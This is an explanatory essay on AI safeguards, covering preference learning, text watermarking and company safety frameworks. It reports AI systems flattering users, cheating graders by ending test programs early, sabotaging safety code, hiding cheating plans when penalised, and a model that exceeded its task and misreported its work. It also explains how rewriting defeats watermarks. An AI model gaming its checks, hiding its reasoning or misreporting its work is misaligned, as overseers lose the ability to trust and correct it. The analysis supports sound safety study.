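The inventors of preference learning also got much more feedback. They could see within hours whether a simulated robot had learned its task, while MIRI's researchers had no machine on which to test a theorem about superintelligence. The inventors worked for the companies that later built the chatbots, so they did not have to persuade an outside developer, whereas Szilárd had to persuade Joliot.

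The comparison is not entirely fair to the older programme. By 2017 reinforcement learning with large neural networks was already a success, so Paul Christiano and colleagues had less to foresee. They also built on years of research into human ratings. The two programmes overlapped too, since Christiano had written a technical report for MIRI in 2014. Some of the value of MIRI's work may lie in the people it drew into the field, which is hard to measure.

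### Is a better product a safeguard?

Preference learning partly fits the definition of a safeguard. Its inventors gave worries about AI with the wrong goals as one reason for the work, and InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But customers wanted a model that did what they asked, so OpenAI would have had good reason to use the method even if it cared nothing about safety.

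Its rapid spread therefore shows that developers will adopt a safeguard that improves the product, but it is little evidence of whether they will accept one that makes the product worse. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original training back in. The American navy had no similar remedy when it considered a safer explosive for its missiles, and it kept the more dangerous one.

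Some critics go further and argue that preference learning did harm by speeding up AI progress. They say it made language models pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, and ChatGPT's success then attracted investment in more powerful ones. Christiano replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), that without the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Christiano also argued that researchers needed to try the simplest approach before they could improve on it.

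The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but its direction seems clear. A safeguard that makes a technology much more useful will usually bring more money into it. MIRI also credits ChatGPT with starting a much wider discussion of the danger of extinction, which the critics might welcome. That discussion is why the institute now thinks governments might act.

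### Flattery and gamed grades

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. OpenAI encountered this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

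A related failure occurs when a system learns to score well without doing the work. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but learned to get a pass by ending the program before all the tests ran. In June the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. The rate was under 1% on another set, probably because o3 could not see the scoring code there. Automatic tests graded the work in these examples, so human preferences did not cause the cheating. But as in the last step of the 2017 method, the systems were trained to maximise a score that stands in for what people want.

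A model that learns to cheat may also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials, although nobody had trained it to do so.

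Punishing cheating does not reliably stop it. When the OpenAI researchers penalised their model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Soares and colleagues had predicted something close to this in 2015, arguing that a penalty for deception would give a machine an incentive to find kinds of deception the penalty did not cover. Their prediction is among the best evidence that the early theorists understood the problem, even though they had no solution.

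Christiano now thinks the problem could be catastrophic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning is a forecast, and the failures so far have been far smaller than a takeover, but he is one of the method's inventors and has little reason to exaggerate its flaws.

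### When is safety work worth most?

Yann LeCun's remark about turbojets is one side of a longer dispute over when to do this research. In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people working close to the danger can see what they need, but that some kinds of work are worth more when done early. It is easier to change a field's direction while it is small, and people who learn skills or recruit colleagues early have longer to benefit. Some research also has to proceed one step at a time, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on building up the field and choosing its direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

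By that standard, MIRI did too much detailed research too soon, though its workshops and its support for other research groups were well timed.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2015 for starting alignment research early. Sceptics had compared this to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have proposed locking up the punch cards. Alexander replied that early researchers should look for problems that affect broad classes of minds, and leave the code for later. For example, any system trained by rewards may find a way to obtain the reward without doing the task. Alexander said he would be very surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor mathematical decision-making, and he was right about reinforcement learning.

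Alexander also argued that waiting for evidence could be dangerous, because a system might behave well until it was clever enough to cheat. He doubted that even a human-level AI could tamper with its own rewards. Models found ways to cheat their graders well before reaching human level, which gave researchers years of small failures to study. This partly supports LeCun's belief that problems will appear gradually, but it is less reassuring about cheating that a model hides.

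The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that some work must wait until the final stage, such as checking a powerful system's code for bugs. But he thinks this is no reason to hurry towards that stage, which will come anyway, or to save most of the effort for it. Researchers will then know more but have very little time, and hiring ten times as many people won't make a new idea arrive ten times faster. Seeing a failure does not tell anyone how to fix it, and a hasty repair may only hide it, as the penalty did in OpenAI's experiment.

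Another researcher objected that hardly anyone wants to hurry for the reason Byrnes gives. The more serious argument is that building stronger AI now gives people longer to study it before it becomes dangerous. That depends on whether building it now would make later progress slower than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to know.

AI may do much of the late work, which could change how much early work is worth doing. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw this in 2014 and chose problems they thought nobody could safely hand over to AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its makers is a poor choice to design the methods for controlling it. If they are right, even a huge amount of late work by AI can't fully replace early work by humans.

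Work on preference learning began five years before ChatGPT, when researchers had systems to experiment on but no urgent deadline. Research of this kind seems worth starting as soon as anyone can test it. Purely theoretical work is more speculative, and its best result so far has been to identify problems rather than solve them.

### Could safeguards make the final failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work could be harmful even if it does what it is meant to do. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

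Cappelen and colleagues argue from four premises that people should not make AI safer. The first is that a serious failure will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safeguards delay the first failure, so the AI will be more powerful when it comes. The fourth is that people should not do things that they expect to make matters worse. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these do not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

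Suppose a failure of today's AI would kill 10,000 people and a failure of a later system would kill 10 million. A safeguard that only replaces the first disaster with the second makes the outcome a thousand times worse. If it also cuts the chance of the later disaster to one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 with or without the safeguard. A larger cut would make the safeguard worth having.

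Optimists can therefore escape the argument if safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can. Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could cause a disaster. These are good reasons to expect that very high reliability will be difficult to achieve, but they do not show that failure is certain, which the first premise requires.

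Looking only at the first failure may also be a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, it is still right to save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They answer that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but their argument then relies on people learning from small disasters, and elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people can apply such lessons fast enough to keep up with AI. If people learn slowly, allowing a small disaster does little to prevent larger ones.

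Safeguards could also limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that large disasters are hard to undo and that such measures may also delay failure. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since the climber could use them to avoid falling or to slow a fall. The story also leaves out the possibility of persuading her to come down. Developers could use safeguards and still agree to stop development at a certain point.

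The argument is strongest against safeguards that hide signs of trouble. OpenAI's penalty stopped the model from writing down its plans to cheat, but much of the cheating continued, so a developer who relied on the penalty could build a stronger system with the same fault. The Comet's makers made a similar mistake when they relied on a reassuring test result and the aircraft stayed in service. The argument is much weaker against safeguards that remove a fault or make it easier to see. Preference learning belongs partly to both groups, because it made models behave better overall but also taught them to seem better than they were.

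The two programmes give mixed evidence on the anticipation doubt. MIRI's researchers foresaw several real problems but developed tools that did not fit the systems people built, while preference learning suited language models although nobody had predicted them. MIRI's agenda, which never produced a usable design, supports the application doubt, but preference learning counts strongly against it. The rapid spread of preference learning counts only weakly against the adoption doubt, because it also gave developers a better product. Cases of models flattering users and exploiting flaws in how they are graded strongly support the performance doubt. Neither programme has yet had its most important test, on a system much more capable than the people trying to control it.

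## Watermarks for AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in an AI system's word choices that a detector can find with a secret key. Watermarks are a harder test of whether developers will adopt a safeguard than preference learning, which spread quickly because it made chatbots more useful to paying customers. A watermark helps teachers, editors and readers identify AI-written text, but the customer who asked for the text gains nothing and may not want others to know that an AI wrote it.

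Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, designed such a watermark in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from that November, the month ChatGPT came out, Aaronson said that most of the harmful uses of a language model he could think of required hiding the model's involvement. Students would have to hide it to cheat, and so would propagandists flooding blogs with comments. A reliable watermark would make most of these uses harder.

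### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's models in 2022 had about 100,000 to choose from. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the company's software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The soup was", for example, the model might give "hot" a probability of 70% and "warm" 30%, so the software would pick "hot" about seven times in ten.

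Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. The software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function, which gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. Nobody can tell these numbers from random ones without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them later. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it.

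Suppose "hot" gets r = 0.5 and "warm" gets r = 0.4:

- "hot" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37.
- "warm" scores 0.4^(1/0.3), or about 0.05.

The software writes "hot". It would have chosen "warm" if that word's r had been above about 0.74. The less likely a word is, the higher its r must be for the software to choose it.

On average, the formula picks each word with the probability the model assigned it. With two words, the proof is short. The chance that the score of "warm" falls below some value x is x^0.3. The chance that the score of "hot" falls in a narrow band of width dx around x is 0.7x^(−0.3) dx. For "hot" to win with a score in that band, both must happen. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.7 dx, because the powers of x cancel. Adding up all the bands from 0 to 1 gives 0.7, the model's original probability for "hot". *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from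 Meta, gives the general proof and credits it to Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, the OpenAI engineer who built the prototype.

With a fixed key, Aaronson's scheme always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so a user who asks for another version gets the first one again. A text that repeats a phrase can also get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues reduce this repetition by switching at random between two keys. In their 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text.

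### How a detector scores a text

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recalculates r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r), where ln is the natural logarithm. An r of 0.5 adds 0.69, and an r of 0.99 adds 4.61. In unmarked text the values of r are random, and the average score is 1 per token. Marked text scores higher because tokens with a high r were more likely to be chosen. If every choice were a 70/30 choice like the one about soup, the average would be about 1.45.

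The table shows why longer texts are easier to judge. The gap between marked and ordinary text grows in proportion to length, while the chance variation in ordinary text grows only with the square root of length.

| Tokens | Average total, ordinary text | Typical variation | Average total, marked text | Gap ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 36 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 145 | 4.5 |
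| 400 | 400 | 20 | 579 | 9.0 |

Because the scores of ordinary text follow a known pattern, the developer can choose the false alarm rate in advance. For texts of 100 tokens, a detector that flags totals above 125 will wrongly flag about one ordinary text in 100.

Watermarks are harder to detect in real writing because many words are almost certain. After "the United States of", the model will nearly always choose "America", whatever that word's r. If every choice were 99/1, the average score would be only 1.05, and a text would need about 8,600 tokens to stand out as clearly as 100 tokens of 70/30 choices. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) describes a more efficient detector for Aaronson's scheme, but no detector can find a watermark if the model has no choice of words. Essays are therefore easier to mark than mathematics or recipes. Aaronson said that a few hundred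 tokens seemed to be enough for the prototype.

Rewriting a text weakens the watermark because it replaces the words that carry the signal. Aaronson said in 2022 that small edits would leave the watermark in place but that enough effort would defeat it. People can also avoid it by using a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because whoever runs the model controls the software that picks the words.

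OpenAI could instead have kept a copy of everything ChatGPT wrote and searched those copies for suspicious texts. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but worried that the search results could reveal how other people were using the system.

### Why OpenAI held its version back

Aaronson hoped OpenAI would add the watermark to its next models. In summer 2023, OpenAI, Google and others promised the White House that they would develop ways to show users when content was AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The detailed terms of this voluntary commitment covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could leave text unmarked without breaking its promise.

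A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents and people familiar with the project, that OpenAI had argued about the text watermark for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of those people told the newspaper, in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The documents described the method as 99.9% effective, though according to *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a news summary, this applied only when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The watermark was far better than the detector OpenAI had released in January 2023, which tried to recognise AI writing without a hidden mark. According to Digital Trends, the older detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it.

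In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a *Journal* passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks, and according to Digital Trends, 69% thought a detection tool would be unreliable and would probably lead to false accusations of cheating.

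OpenAI gave its reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, without mentioning the survey. It wrote that the method was highly accurate and survived local changes, but that bad actors could easily defeat it by rewriting the whole text. It had prioritized images, audio and video because it thought they carried more risk.

It also worried that the mark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Their text would carry the mark more often than text by people who don't need the help. A watermark detector would not mistake a foreign writer's unaided English for a machine's, because it doesn't judge style.

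Another concern was that even a low error rate could lead to many false accusations. If the detector flagged one human-written essay in 1,000, a school system that checked a million such essays would accuse 1,000 innocent students.

In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that people can get around every detection method, but that most students who cheat put in little effort. He said a watermark would be "one more tool in the digital arsenal". He also said that OpenAI had been wary from the beginning of offering a public detector, because attackers could use it too.

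### Google's SynthID

Google began watermarking AI images in 2023 with a system called SynthID, which it later extended to text, audio and video. Its chatbot, Gemini, uses the text version.

SynthID picks each word by a tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so likely words may enter more than once. It then gives each candidate a secret number and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher number in each pair advances, and each round uses new numbers. The winner tends to have high numbers in every round, and a detector can check for this pattern. Because the initial draw is random, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

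Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a live test of this method in *Nature* in 2024. They compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference. This is strong evidence that the mark doesn't noticeably harm quality. But users were rating single answers, so the trial could not show whether they would object to the marking itself, which was the question in OpenAI's survey.

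OpenAI now uses SynthID for its images and, since 31 July 2026, for some of its audio. It developed a different system for text.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces so that machines can recognise them as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* reports that companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

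The law requires methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but does not specify how well a mark must work. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking methods on similar qualities, including how easily outsiders can check for the mark, and described the methods as promising but not yet mature.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the law. Its first part covers companies that provide AI systems, and its second covers those that use them, who must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The code does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic,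 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have committed to it, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic to introduce invisible watermarks to Claude-generated text*.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. The act requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but does not cover text.

### Compliance in 2026

Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from its Claude models. According to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026), models released in the EU from 2 August carry the watermark from launch, and Anthropic will add it to older models later. Anthropic applies it worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services.

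Some users were angry. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a tool should not give up "an iota of clarity" to hide clues in the text. Distortion-free marking addresses much of this complaint, because the mark does not favour worse words on average. But it does not help people who object to any mark at all, such as the consultants and programmers who feared awkward questions from clients about work they had written themselves and had only asked Claude to check.

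Their fear has some basis. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Text that Claude only lightly proofread may contain too little of the mark to detect. The mark therefore shows that Claude handled a text, but not who wrote it. Users cannot yet check their own work, although Anthropic plans to offer a free detection service.

This tested the prediction in OpenAI's survey. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that dozens of people posted that they had cancelled their subscriptions. But Anthropic had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations, according to Shah's *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down any losses, and its figures covered only the first days, but they still suggest that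 far fewer people leave over a watermark than say they would.

OpenAI followed on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. By default, its system, textGrain, marks text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

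TextGrain lets developers limit how much of the model's unpredictability the mark uses up, so that answers to the same prompt still vary. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that, in a separate test of the longer passages, modest edits cut detection from 92% to 66% and heavier edits cut it to 17%. The outside researchers Desmarais interviewed had only just received access and had not begun their own tests.

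TextGrain's mark is also harder to find in edited text than Aaronson's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved this for very long texts and traced the loss to the way textGrain is built rather than to the budget itself. Suppose a text has n tokens, a share of about n^(−a) still carries the mark after editing, and the model chooses a token other than the most likely one with probability about n^(−b). The best possible detector can find Aaronson's mark if 2a + b is less than 1, but it can find the basic form of textGrain only if a + b is less than ½. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, then 2a + b is 0.8 and a + b is 0.6, so a detector could find Aaronson's mark but not textGrain's.

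### Was OpenAI right to wait?

OpenAI's technical objections were correct. In its own 2026 tests, editing removed much of the signal, and anyone determined to deceive can remove the mark. A 1% false-alarm rate is also far too high to justify punishing students based on the detector's result alone.

A watermark can be worth having even if it is a weak safeguard, because it takes little computation. The method doesn't change the neural network itself, and Sander and colleagues found that their version added at most 0.3% to the time spent picking tokens. Even a watermark that catches only careless cheats would catch many people. The harm from false alarms also depends partly on how people use the result, since a teacher could treat a flag as a reason to talk to a student and not as proof.

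The mark's weakness also doesn't explain why OpenAI acted when it did. Aaronson had described the problem of rewriting in 2022, and textGrain has the same problem. Better detection cannot be the reason for the launch either, because the new mark is harder to find than the old one in heavily edited text. TextGrain preserves more variety, which may have removed one objection to the product. But the law also changed, and OpenAI turned the mark on by default only where the law applies.

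OpenAI may have made that choice because it sincerely believes that text watermarks do more harm than good, or because it wants to lose as few customers as possible, especially to competitors that don't watermark their text. The internal documents show that it knew about the commercial risk, but not how much that risk influenced the decision. Google used SynthID before any European requirement applied, which suggests that a large company could bear the cost.

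OpenAI could have tested its objections sooner. A small trial in 2023, with marked text and a detector for selected researchers, would have driven away few customers and could have shown how often the mark survived ordinary use. OpenAI began giving researchers access only in October 2026, more than three years after the tool was reportedly ready. The company was right that the safeguard was weak, but that does not justify waiting so long to find out whether it was useful.

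The case counts against the anticipation doubt, though only over a few years. Aaronson's 2022 method suits any model that picks words by probability, and he foresaw its main weakness. The case also counts against the application doubt for companies that run their own models, since the mark costs little and readers do not notice it, but it supports that doubt for open-weight models. OpenAI's delay supports the adoption doubt, while Google's early use of SynthID counts against it. Anthropic marks text worldwide, which goes further than the EU requires, but it began only when the law took effect. The performance doubt has strong support because editing easily weakens the mark. Whether watermarks reduce cheating or propaganda remains untested.

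## AI companies' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and states what it will do if a model has them, such as adding safeguards, holding back the release or stopping training. Keeping such a promise can cost far more than watermarking text, because the company may have to give up a product while its competitors keep selling theirs.

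### How a framework works

Companies set a threshold for each dangerous ability. A typical one is the point at which a model could help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. Staff test new models for signs of the ability, and if a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to add the stronger safeguards it promised.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

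The safeguards are mostly software and security measures. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse that it was building for more capable models. The company checks who is asking for access. Separate AI programs called classifiers check requests and answers as they appear and can block them. Slower programs search past conversations for anything the classifiers missed. If someone gets past these protections, staff fix the flaw and retrain the classifiers. Other measures protect the model from theft, for example by requiring several people to approve access to it.

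The company that wants to sell a model also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The armed services had the same conflict of interest when they reviewed their own nuclear weapons.

### From one company to an industry

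Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

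Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one, had published no framework by the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Google had a framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia have also published frameworks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the commitments made at Seoul and had no framework when the deadline passed.

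### What the revisions changed

Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes. After the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also promised a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but then found that nobody could predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

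A more serious lapse concerned a promise Anthropic made in 2023, when it sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), described the first three, and said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as promised. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that the current policy contained thresholds for the next level. But that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

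The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Under the old policy, the company had pledged to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be confident that the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

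In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every few months, a Risk Report on all its models. Later revisions allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will elect most of Anthropic's board, to request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, finds the reports valuable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, although they still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it will not keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but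 thinks the company broke promises that others had relied on and that this will make later agreements between companies harder.

I think the claims about honesty and damage are both right, but the old pledge mattered most in exactly the situation Anthropic now cites as its reason for dropping it.

 A company hardly needs a promise to be careful when its competitors are being careful too.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Fortune (2025) reported that a new clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may do this only if the overall level of risk does not rise. The revision also added public reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

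By August 2026, OpenAI had said that the original version of that framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company set new requirements for safe development and paused its largest training run.

### Why a developer might cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three researchers at Oxford, worked out the logic of "competitors are blazing ahead" in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), ten years before any company had a framework. The paper describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

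Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The term e measures enmity: at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

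Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. The risk depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | The winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 1/3, or 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 5/12, or 42% |

In the first case, each team has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 50.5%. But its chance of both winning and avoiding disaster is 0.505 × 0.99, or just under 50%, so it gains nothing from the cut.

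If both teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of success. When the leader chooses 0.4, the rival can draw level only by dropping every precaution, and its victory would then certainly cause disaster. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and only a leader with a lead of 1 or more can choose complete safety without giving its rival a chance to overtake it and succeed.

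Less hostility between teams lowers the risk. When both teams' capabilities are known, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to about 23%. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. If e is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

The result about information complicates the case for openness, since a report that informs the public also lets competitors see how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when hostility is low and precautions slow development a lot, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength. They also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. The model also leaves out governments, which can't act on dangers they don't know about.

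Real competition between AI companies is less stark than in this model. Companies release a new AI system every few months instead of racing once for a single prize, and a company whose product harms people can lose customers or face lawsuits. The model still explains how companies that would all prefer to be careful can end up taking large risks.

### When self-governance has worked

Developers have sometimes restrained themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private actors cooperated to reduce a danger with little government help. Out of 20 leads, it found six that somewhat resembled AI. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy about fission and the Asilomar rules.

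Such efforts seemed more likely when the danger was prominent, the government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and both respected scientists and gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, supported them. For example, four companies once controlled 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA, and the big drug companies that bought from them pressed them to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The evidence is thin because the study involved only an hour or two of work on each lead, and most of its six cases came from biology.

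AI in 2026 meets some of these conditions. The danger has become prominent because AI models broke into real computer systems over the summer, and eminent scientists have warned about it. Only a few companies build the most capable models, though these companies are in competing countries.

The other two conditions are weaker. Some American states have passed laws, but the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The obvious gatekeepers are the firms that supply chips and computing power, but they have money at stake, whereas a journal editor in 1940 lost very little by holding back a paper on fission. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft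 were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. It had improved in other ways, including being less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra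 Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

The decision is evidence that developers will not always put a release first. OpenAI gave up a finished product just before its annual developer conference, though no law required it to. The sacrifice was limited, however, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and few customers would want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Jain also described bad behavior rather than a dangerous ability that had crossed a threshold, so the episode is better evidence of OpenAI's general standards than of how its framework works.

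### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's framework has faced a more direct test. One of the framework's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2026 the company clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress take one. The danger is that new models could arrive faster than anyone can check them.

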